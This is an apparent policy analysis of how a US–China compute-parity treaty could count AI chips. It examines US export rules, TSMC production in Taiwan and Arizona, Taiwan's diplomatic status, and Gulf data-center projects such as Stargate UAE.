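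Computing power located in allied countries counts toward neither the American nor the Chinese total. An H200 in Germany, Japan or the Emirates is left out even if Microsoft or Amazon owns it or a Chinese company rents it, while a Japanese company's H200 in Virginia counts toward the American total. This is a location test applied to the two countries alone, as in the SALT ceilings. It is probably the easiest of the tests to check, because the exporter knows where it shipped the chips and the United States government can compare that with customs records. But chips can move after delivery, and the formula does not account for those that do.

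BIS took some account of remote use. Exporters must name the intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and several other places, and confirm that no military or intelligence user will get access. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment. These conditions help BIS decide whether to grant a license, but they don't affect the ratio.

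BIS said the conditions were meant to keep the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding what the United States has or can supply. That goal is close to the purpose of a parity ratio, since both concern relative strength. But the cap only limits what American sellers may apply to sell. It does not entitle China to its side of the 2:1 ratio, and BIS can refuse a license even when sales are far below the cap.

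### The ultimate-parent test

Under the January 2026 rule, BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses for H200s going to Chinese companies' premises outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to import an H200 into Shanghai than into a data center it owns in Kuala Lumpur.

BIS identifies these buyers with a phrase it introduced for chips in October 2023. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains, exporters then began to need a license to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, "or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" there. Export lawyers call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's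 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose.

To apply the test, an exporter checks where the customer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. If either headquarters is in China, the customer counts as Chinese. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet firm therefore counts as Chinese, even if the firm owns it through another subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.

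The test is deliberately one-sided, counting a company as Chinese if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a treaty could not copy it as it stands. An American company's Shanghai subsidiary counts as Chinese because its own headquarters are in Shanghai. If China wrote the same test for American companies, that subsidiary would also count as American through its parent, and both countries would claim its chips. A ratio would have to use either the company's own headquarters or its ultimate parent's. The parent's location is more useful, since companies can create subsidiaries wherever they like.

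Even then, the test is hard to apply to companies with no clear parent. Two firms from different countries may each own half of a joint venture. A group founded in China may move its top company to Singapore but keep its engineers and customers in China, and on the wording alone it would no longer count as Chinese. BIS seems aware of this problem, because under its latest rule data centers and exporters must also look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries.

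Exporters were unsure whether the ultimate-parent requirement had survived the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reported in June that BIS had confirmed that the requirement still applied, because it predates that rule. A separate rule, the "Affiliates Rule", would extend restrictions on specifically listed companies to firms they own at least half of. It is on hold until January 10, 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

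### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, the ultimate-parent test applied to chips a Chinese company bought, but not to chips it rented. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in someone else's data center. The US government acted after Chinese companies had done this on a large scale.

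The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrowed the gap by making chip license requirements depend on whom a data center will serve. It does not regulate cloud rental itself. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it is going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that meets the ultimate-parent test. The bureau decides on these licenses case by case.

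Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The same threshold is about 5,070 chips for the much weaker H20. Both numbers are small compared with the clusters of many thousands of chips that companies use to train large models.

Operators could stay below the threshold by dividing a rental among several buildings, so BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 700 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides about 11.1 million TPP, just below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined total is about 22.1 million and the operator's suppliers need a license.

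The rule also covers data centers that change customers after the chips arrive. If a center in Brazil buys chips to serve local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the rental counts as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license. Centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get one.

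This is the closest thing in American law to an access test, but it would need changes before it could be used to calculate a national total. Suppliers use the threshold to determine when to apply for a license, and nobody has to add up the rentals below it. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of 100 unconnected operators would have 70,000 without crossing the threshold at any of them. TPP also measures speed, not hours of use, so a one-week rental and a three-year rental of the same chips have the same TPP.

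BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat. Under a treaty with the same exemption, identical chips rented by the same company could count or not depending on the program they were running that day.

### Five countries and an exception for American owners

Separately from remote access, the November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these five countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Rescinding the Diffusion Rule also restored the license requirements that had applied to several groups of countries before 2025.

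Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia could therefore need a license for its chips, while an identical American-owned one there would only need to have its shipments reported. The American owner could still need a license to rent more than 760 H100s to a Chinese company, because the remote-access control applies regardless of who owns the data center.

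The government presumably exempts American companies from the license requirement because it can inspect and punish them more easily than foreign ones. That is a sensible reason, but it means Washington in effect treats American-owned chips in Malaysia as more securely under its control than other chips there. Chinese negotiators could then argue that chips under American control should count as American.

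The three rules assign the same machines differently. In the earlier example, an American company owns 100,000 H100s, keeps them in the Emirates and rents them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Under the Diffusion Rule, they would have counted against the American owner's allowance for a single country. The January 2026 ratio does not count them for anyone. The remote-access rule treats them as compute for a Chinese company, and their 1.58 billion TPP is about 130 times the threshold.

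The rules can use different tests without contradiction because BIS wrote them to stop particular transfers, not to measure a balance. But American negotiators could not justify their preferred test simply by pointing to existing practice, because China could find a precedent for any of the other tests in the same body of law.

### Reactions to the remote-access rule

China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule took effect two days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

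Industry lawyers have focused on how the rule works. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12-million threshold and the method for adding up linked sites. Some operators may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest of their networks. The firm also calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators have a fair point, since the government had told them for 17 years that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules.

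The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a complaint from a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

The government defends the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. If a Chinese company needs a license to buy a chip, it makes little sense to let the company rent thousands without one. The administration also says it wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate business, and it can cite the exemption for recommender systems and the case-by-case review as evidence that the rule is not a complete ban.

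Host countries have less reason to be satisfied. A data center in Thailand or Brazil may lose a large customer under a law that its government had no part in making, while American-owned competitors get chips more easily. The US government replies that these countries carry a higher risk of diversion, and it has threatened any country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export system. By contrast, Hungary and Poland accepted limits under the CFE Treaty in exchange for limits on the Soviet army.

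The rule may still change. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

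## Taiwanese chip factories

American export rules also apply to the factories that make AI chips, most of which belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A treaty that counted only installed chips would ignore these factories, although they largely determine how many chips the United States can install next year. To count them, the parties would have to decide whose factories they are, and China claims Taiwan as its territory.

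### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to foundries such as TSMC, which make chips for other companies. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a 12-inch silicon disc that yields dozens of processors, or logic dies. A packaging plant then mounts each die on a shared base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which come from South Korea. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The research group Epoch AI estimates that fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before.

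Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90 percent. The German broadcaster DW puts its share of the most advanced chips used in AI at over 90 percent. Lower figures usually refer to a wider market. Focus Taiwan, citing the research firm TrendForce, reported that TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the foundry business for all kinds of chips in the second quarter of 2026.

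Factory capacity is a poor measure of AI production. Epoch AI estimates that foundries made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in the period that supplied 2025's chips, and that the four big AI designers used only about 12 percent of them, or roughly 400,000. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and other products. A treaty that counted every advanced wafer as AI compute would have overstated AI production about eightfold.

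The same four companies used more than 90 percent of the CoWoS capacity and of the high-bandwidth memory, so packaging would have been a much better measure. Packaging was still scarce in July 2026, when TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the shortage was limiting customers' growth. AI chips' share of wafers is rising quickly, so a conversion factor from wafers to compute would soon be out of date. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites a forecast that AI processors could take 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027.

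### Taiwan and Arizona

TSMC's first factory in Arizona is increasing its output of 4-nanometer chips, the third should receive equipment in September 2027, and work has begun on the site of the fourth (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC has finished the building for the second factory and moved the start of volume production there up to the third quarter of 2027 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). In July the company raised its planned investment in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion. The plan now covers 12 factories and a research center (Chen, 2026, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*).

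TSMC does not publish Arizona's wafer output, but one customer's orders give some idea of the scale. Arizona is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip were the size of an iPhone processor, about 500 would fit on a wafer:

100,000,000 chips ÷ 500 per wafer = 200,000 wafers a year

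That is about 6 percent of the advanced wafers in Epoch AI's estimate. The figure leaves out Arizona's other customers, including Nvidia, and some of Apple's chips may be smaller. Taiwan still clearly makes the great majority of these wafers. Thirteen more advanced fabrication and packaging plants are planned there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad.

A die made in Arizona may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging before it becomes a usable chip. This was true of Nvidia's first wafer of Blackwell AI processors from Arizona, which the company presented in October 2025. TSMC has since signed a 10-year deal with the packaging company Amkor to do more of this work in the United States.

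### Four ways to count one month's output

Suppose TSMC finishes AI chips totaling 1 million H100-equivalents in a month, 950,000 of them in Taiwan and 50,000 in Arizona. American designers ordered 900,000, and designers from other countries, excluding China, ordered the rest. Chinese factories make another 100,000 for Chinese customers. Buyers later install 600,000 of TSMC's H100-equivalents in the United States, 50,000 in China and 350,000 elsewhere. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out smaller producers such as Samsung and Intel.

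| What the treaty counts | United States | China | Neither | US : China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, by location of the factory | 50,000 | 100,000 | 950,000 | 0.5:1 |
| Output, by owner of the factory | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0:1 |
| Output, by customer who ordered it | 900,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 9:1 |
| Only installed chips, by location | 600,000 | 150,000 | 350,000 | 4:1 |

Counting factories by location gives the United States half as much capacity as China, which is a badly misleading picture of who will have the chips. Counting by owner is worse, because TSMC has its headquarters in Hsinchu and the ultimate-parent test therefore makes even its Arizona plants Taiwanese. TSMC's New York share listing does not change that result. The test would also be hard to apply to Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing the use of its capacity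 and that TSMC would have to operate any such plant, whoever owned it.

Counting by customer comes closest to showing who controls the supply, and it is feasible. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset of the estimated capacity that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's published revenue for each process by an estimated price per wafer. Treaty inspectors could ask TSMC for the actual figures.

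However, the company that orders a wafer is often not the one that will use the chips. Google keeps most of its chips, but Nvidia sells to almost everyone. In the example, the 50,000 TSMC chips that end up in China count as American because an American company designed them. The customer may also be a front for another company. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip matching one that Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

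Counting only installed chips avoids these difficulties but leaves out chips still in production. At 1 million H100-equivalents a month, 16 weeks of production comes to about 3.7 million, none of which would count under the treaty until installed. To cover this gap, the parties could require advance notice of orders, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for warships under construction for countries outside the treaty.

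If the parties added factory output to installed chips, they could count a chip twice, once when it left TSMC and again when it entered a data center. A rule that counts chips by where they are produced could also double-count a die that TSMC fabricates in Arizona and packages in Taiwan, unless the treaty specified which step determines the location. If the parties counted chips both by customer and by place of installation, an Nvidia chip installed in Shanghai could count toward both the United States and China.

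If a chip counted as Taiwanese because Taiwan performs an indispensable step in making it, the same reasoning would also make it Dutch and South Korean. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most high-bandwidth memory. The parties would have to choose a single step to count or divide credit for each chip among the countries.

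### Taiwan's status in a counting clause

The usual treaty language of "states" and "territory" would cause trouble over Taiwan even if the numbers were small. Beijing says Taiwan is part of China. Washington has recognized the People's Republic as China's government since 1979. It "acknowledges" Beijing's position on Taiwan without endorsing it, and does not recognize Taiwan as a state. The government in Taipei says that it and the People's Republic are not subordinate to each other.

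China could hardly sign a clause that called Taiwan a third state, and the United States could hardly sign one that put Taiwan's factories in Chinese territory. But when chips are counted, each government has a reason to want the opposite of its diplomatic position. If the factories in the example counted as Chinese, the monthly US–China ratio would be 50,000 to 1,050,000, or 1:21. Under a 4:1 ceiling on output, China would be far over its limit because of factories it does not control. Beijing would presumably want to keep its claim to Taiwan without having Taiwan's chips counted as Chinese.

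Other agreements have got around the problem by avoiding the word "state":

| Body or rule | Wording for Taiwan |
|---|---|
| World Trade Organization, since 2002 | "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, since 1991 | "Chinese Taipei", a member "economy" |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, since 2004 | "Chinese Taipei", a "fishing entity" |
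| US foundry rule of January 2025 | "Taiwan or a destination specified in" certain country groups |

China belongs to all three international bodies, so it can accept such formulas. The fisheries case is especially useful because a fishing entity can agree to be bound by the convention's rules without becoming a party to it as a state. A compute treaty could create a similar "manufacturing entity". But Taiwan takes part in each of these bodies on its own behalf, whereas a treaty between the United States and China would count its factories without its participation.

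Inspection in Taiwan also has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a 1971 agreement with the United States and the government in Taipei, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. The agency's reports refer to "Taiwan, China", a name the government there dislikes, but the inspections have continued for more than half a century.

The least provocative solution would probably be to list the factories by name and address, much as the 1922 treaty listed battleships, and leave out country headings. The parties could add a disclaimer like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which nothing done while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens a claim to territory there. This would settle how to refer to the factories but not which country's total they count toward. If the treaty counted only installed chips, the sovereignty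 problem would be limited to data centers in Taiwan.

### How far Washington directs the output

The strongest argument for counting TSMC's AI output as American is that the United States already decides much of where it may go. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept BIS's worldwide claim of authority over chips made with American technology.

A rule on foundries goes further. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), TSMC has to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, whatever the customer says about it. It then needs a license to ship the chip anywhere in the world, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

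- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, about three quarters of them American.
- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, has no Chinese parent, and lets the foundry report on its orders. Since April 2026 it must also have applied for the approved list.
- The foundry or an approved packager confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The basic limit is 30 billion, and an H100 has 80 billion.

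Every quarter, the foundry tells BIS the designer, the product and the quantity sold. The US government therefore already receives the kind of data on these designers that a treaty counting by customer would need.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips require a license. A designer in Malaysia now has fewer than one in Germany. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the change was meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries, but it could also hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers.

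Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, an exporter must meet the 2:1 cap and also certify that making the chips will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check such certifications. The H200 is made on TSMC's 5-nanometer family of processes, and TrendForce described that capacity as fully used in the second quarter of 2026. Read strictly, the condition would therefore rule out almost any new production for China, because an American customer could have used the same wafers.

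Washington also uses tariffs. In January 2026, the unofficial representative offices of the United States and Taiwan signed terms under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and Taipei would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States offered lower tariffs and exempted some chip imports from its special semiconductor tariffs. A Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States could import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying those tariffs, and 1.5 times its capacity once the factory was finished.

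These powers let Washington block or discourage a shipment, but none lets it order TSMC to make a chip in Taiwan. Wei told investors in July that TSMC was working with its customers to allocate wafers among different kinds of processor. TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centers to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. The president has more power in Arizona, because the Defense Production Act allows the government to put its own orders first.

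TSMC owns its factories but cannot sell advanced AI chips to China without American permission, much as West Germany owned its Pershing IA missiles while the United States owned the warheads. Beijing could use this resemblance to argue that TSMC's capacity should count as partly American.

### Taipei's position

Taiwan's government cooperates with American export controls and has its own. In 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its list of companies that need a permit to receive strategic goods. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung 2026) presents the island as an indispensable "strategic partner" in semiconductors. Tung is Taiwan's representative to Singapore, so the book is hardly neutral, but it is a fair guide to how Taipei wants others to see Taiwan.

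Taiwan is a US partner but has not agreed to move its chip industry to the United States. After the January deal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun replied that this was impossible. In July, President Trump predicted that TSMC's expansion would give the United States half of the chip market. Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin answered that TSMC had 16 fabrication and packaging plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, and that the United States could not reach that number however much it built, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

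Taipei has a security reason for keeping the factories. Many Taiwanese believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on their chips discourages China from attacking and gives other countries a reason to help if it does. The theory is hard to test, but a government that believes it would be reluctant to let Washington and Beijing agree on the size of the industry. Taipei could also reasonably object to Beijing having more say over its factories than over its weapons, since President Reagan assured it in 1982 that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan.

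Like Hungary and Poland under the CFE Treaty, Taiwan would want something in exchange for being counted, perhaps a promise from China not to interfere with Taiwanese shipping. China would probably refuse to make that promise to a government it does not recognize.

### Blockade, seizure and relocation

A blockade would leave installed chips in place but cut off most new ones. In the earlier example, the United States adds 2 million H100-equivalents a year and China adds 1 million. If a blockade stopped nine tenths of the American additions while China kept adding at its usual rate from its own factories, the United States would add only 200,000 a year to China's 1 million.

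| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.0 million | 1.0 million | 4:1 |
| After one year without a blockade | 6.0 million | 2.0 million | 3:1 |
| After one year of blockade | 4.2 million | 2.0 million | 2.1:1 |
| After two years of blockade | 4.4 million | 3.0 million | 1.5:1 |

A treaty that fixed the ratio at 4:1 would allow China only 1.05 million chips after the first year of blockade, so it could add 50,000 instead of 1 million. This limit is unlikely to deter a blockade, because a government prepared to risk war over Taiwan would hardly stop installing chips to honor a compute treaty. The rule would matter more after an earthquake, when China would have to halt its own construction through no fault of its own. Negotiators would need an exception for accidents and a way to tell which interruptions qualified.

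If China seized the factories, a rule based on location or ownership would count nearly all of TSMC's capacity as China's. Actual production might be close to zero, because the plants need foreign parts, software and engineers, and ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely. The parties could agree in advance that neither may use factories or unfinished chips it has taken by force. This would follow the Washington treaty, which banned a party at war from using warships it was building for another country. Such a clause could not protect the factories, but it would at least deny the party that seized them a legal claim to the extra capacity.

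Relocation is slower and has already begun. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a new process, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. If Arizona's share of TSMC's output in the example rose from 5 to 30 percent, the American total under a factory-location rule would rise from 50,000 to 300,000 a month and the ratio from 0.5:1 to 3:1, even if every customer received the same chips as before. The United States could therefore break a limit on factory capacity by carrying out the investments it has negotiated with Taiwan.

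## Data centers in the Gulf states

Some of the chips that TSMC makes for American designers are bound for the Persian Gulf, where the owner of a data center and the company using it are often from different countries. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have together announced more than 11 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centers, measured by the electricity the computers would draw. In early December 2026, the first two buildings of the largest project were finished but not yet in service.

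### What runs and what is only planned

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares who funds, owns and operates four of the main projects. The table adds later news to that comparison.

| Project | In service, December 2026 | Planned | Owner of the buildings | Operator or main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | None; 200 megawatts (MW) built | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | G42 | OpenAI |
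| Ajman, UAE | None; nearly ready | 100 MW | G42 | Not announced |
| Microsoft cloud, UAE | Yes, size not published | 200 MW more | G42 | Microsoft |
| Amazon cloud, UAE and Bahrain | Partly, after war damage | Not published | Amazon | Amazon |
| Amazon–Humain "AI Zone", Saudi Arabia | None reported | Over $5 billion of investment | Not disclosed | Amazon |
| Humain "AI factories", Saudi Arabia | None reported | 500 MW | Humain | Humain |

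G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. Its subsidiary Khazna builds and runs the data centers. Khazna already operates 30 in the Emirates, and the investment firms MGX (Abu Dhabi) and Silver Lake (United States) own minority stakes in it, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*. In *UAE–US AI Campus*, Nagraj (2026) reported on December 8 that Khazna was about to deliver the Ajman site. The plan to add 200 MW with Microsoft dates from November 2025, according to Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*.

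Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans far more capacity than it has bought chips for. A treaty that counted announcements would therefore credit Saudi Arabia with many chips that nobody has ordered. Humain plans more than 6 GW, and in September 2026 it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At the roughly $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 66 MW. Humain's first announced order from Nvidia was for 18,000 GB300 chips, which would need around 36 MW, or 7 percent of the 500 MW that Humain says they will help fill.

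### The Abu Dhabi campus under three tests

President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the 5 GW campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus's computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

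Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings, with 200 MW, are entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that they will hold 253,000 H100-equivalents and projects about 2.02 million for the full gigawatt in early 2028. On these figures, the last 800 MW would supply seven times as much computing power as the first 200 MW, because newer chips do more work per watt.

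Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. The sources have much less information about the rest of the campus.

| Part of the campus | Location test | Ownership test | Access test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW (253,000 H100-equivalents, built) | Emirates | Probably Emirates | United States |
| Next 800 MW (1.77 million, planned) | Emirates | Probably Emirates | United States |
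| Remaining 4 GW (announced) | Emirates | Unknown, perhaps mostly United States | Mostly United States, if the 2025 terms hold |

The guess about ownership of the last 4 GW is based on a preliminary deal between the two governments. Chavez says the deal would reportedly let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies building there. That split covers the whole country, so it does not show who will own the chips in any particular building.

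The deal also sets its quota in chips rather than performance. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so G42's yearly share of 100,000 chips would come to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly enough for the first 200 MW. To fill the other 800 MW with two more yearly shares, G42 would need chips that each match nearly nine H100s. Nvidia advertises about that speed for its Rubin generation. With Rubin chips, the same quota would provide more than three times as much compute as with GB300s.

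To apply the access test, negotiators would have to define a user. OpenAI will rent the chips, but Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency to advanced models. A ministry that asks a model to summarize a document would be using OpenAI's service, which OpenAI runs on the chips. A treaty could reasonably count only the company that rents the chips as their user, since that company decides what to train and run on them. Otherwise inspectors would have to track every customer of every AI service.

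An ownership test would also currently count any chips G42 owns outside the UAE as Emirati. The company lists AI infrastructure in France, California, Minnesota, Texas and New York.

### What Washington can switch off

In July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates into a more favorable group of countries for exports in general. But advanced AI chips still need a license unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), has three kinds of recipient:

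- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned corporations.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The list sets no limit on quantity. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX. None of this applies to Saudi Arabia, where Chavez expected each purchase to need its own license. In November 2025, the Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 89,000 H100s per company.

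The authorizations for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and nobody has reported a final decision.

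Such a sale could shift every chip G42 owns from the Emirati count to the American one, even if the chips stayed where they were. But if three American companies each bought 20 percent, Americans would own most of G42, yet none of the three would be its parent, and its headquarters could still be in Abu Dhabi. G42 would probably still be Emirati under the ultimate-parent test. BIS has not defined what would make G42 a US company, so it might accept an arrangement that a treaty would classify differently.

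If the authorization lapsed, G42 could keep using the chips it had but would need a license to receive new ones. If it had filled only the first 200 MW by then, it would keep 253,000 H100-equivalents, but the other 87 percent of the planned gigawatt would need new permission. OpenAI and Oracle might be able to buy those chips instead, since their own approvals have no expiry date. An ownership test would then count the chips toward a different country, even though the building and the user stayed the same.

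Security conditions give Washington a second means of control. Chavez expected licenses to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require usage logs and American inspection rights. In April 2026, the State Department tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance" and said that G42's secure computing environment was already operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

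It is less clear how much American officials can see. Jacob Helberg, a State Department undersecretary, told Congress in February G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", which would let Washington check G42's clusters for forbidden access. Two months later, the State Department said G42 and its partners were still exploring the idea.

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement to screen customers and keep Chinese entities out, with financial penalties and arbitration in London. The agreement seems to cover only the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings, and Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE as of October 2025.

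The US government could presumably also order American companies to stop providing repairs, software updates or access to their models. That would quickly hurt G42, especially if OpenAI had to leave, but G42 would still have working chips and could run openly available models on them.

### What the host state controls

The Emirates can act on the machines directly because its police control the site, its courts have jurisdiction over the buildings and staff, and the campus depends on local nuclear, solar and gas power. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The government could cut off that supply in minutes, while an American export ban might take a year or more to have an effect.

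If Abu Dhabi used this power, it would lose its tenants and probably its next shipment of chips, and other American companies would hesitate to build there. But a state may accept such losses in a crisis, which is when a compute treaty would matter most.

G42's position resembles Britain's with Polaris, since it could run the chips it already had but would depend on Washington for the next generation. Unlike Polaris, though, Stargate UAE has an American tenant, and as long as OpenAI rents it, OpenAI will decide what most of its chips do from day to day.

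### Damage from the 2026 Iran war

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon announced that it could not restore access to data stored only in one of its three Emirati "availability zones", which are separately powered groups of data centers. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

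In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was also attacked by Iran. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Emirates will probably spread the later phases over several sites instead of building one 10-square-mile campus. Officials are considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

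Those changes would make a location test harder to apply. Satellite photographs can show two large buildings going up in a desert, but not how many racks of chips are inside a mountain. A treaty would also need a rule for losses. If Iran destroyed 100,000 American chips in Abu Dhabi, the United States would want to replace them, and China might object if the new chips were much faster.

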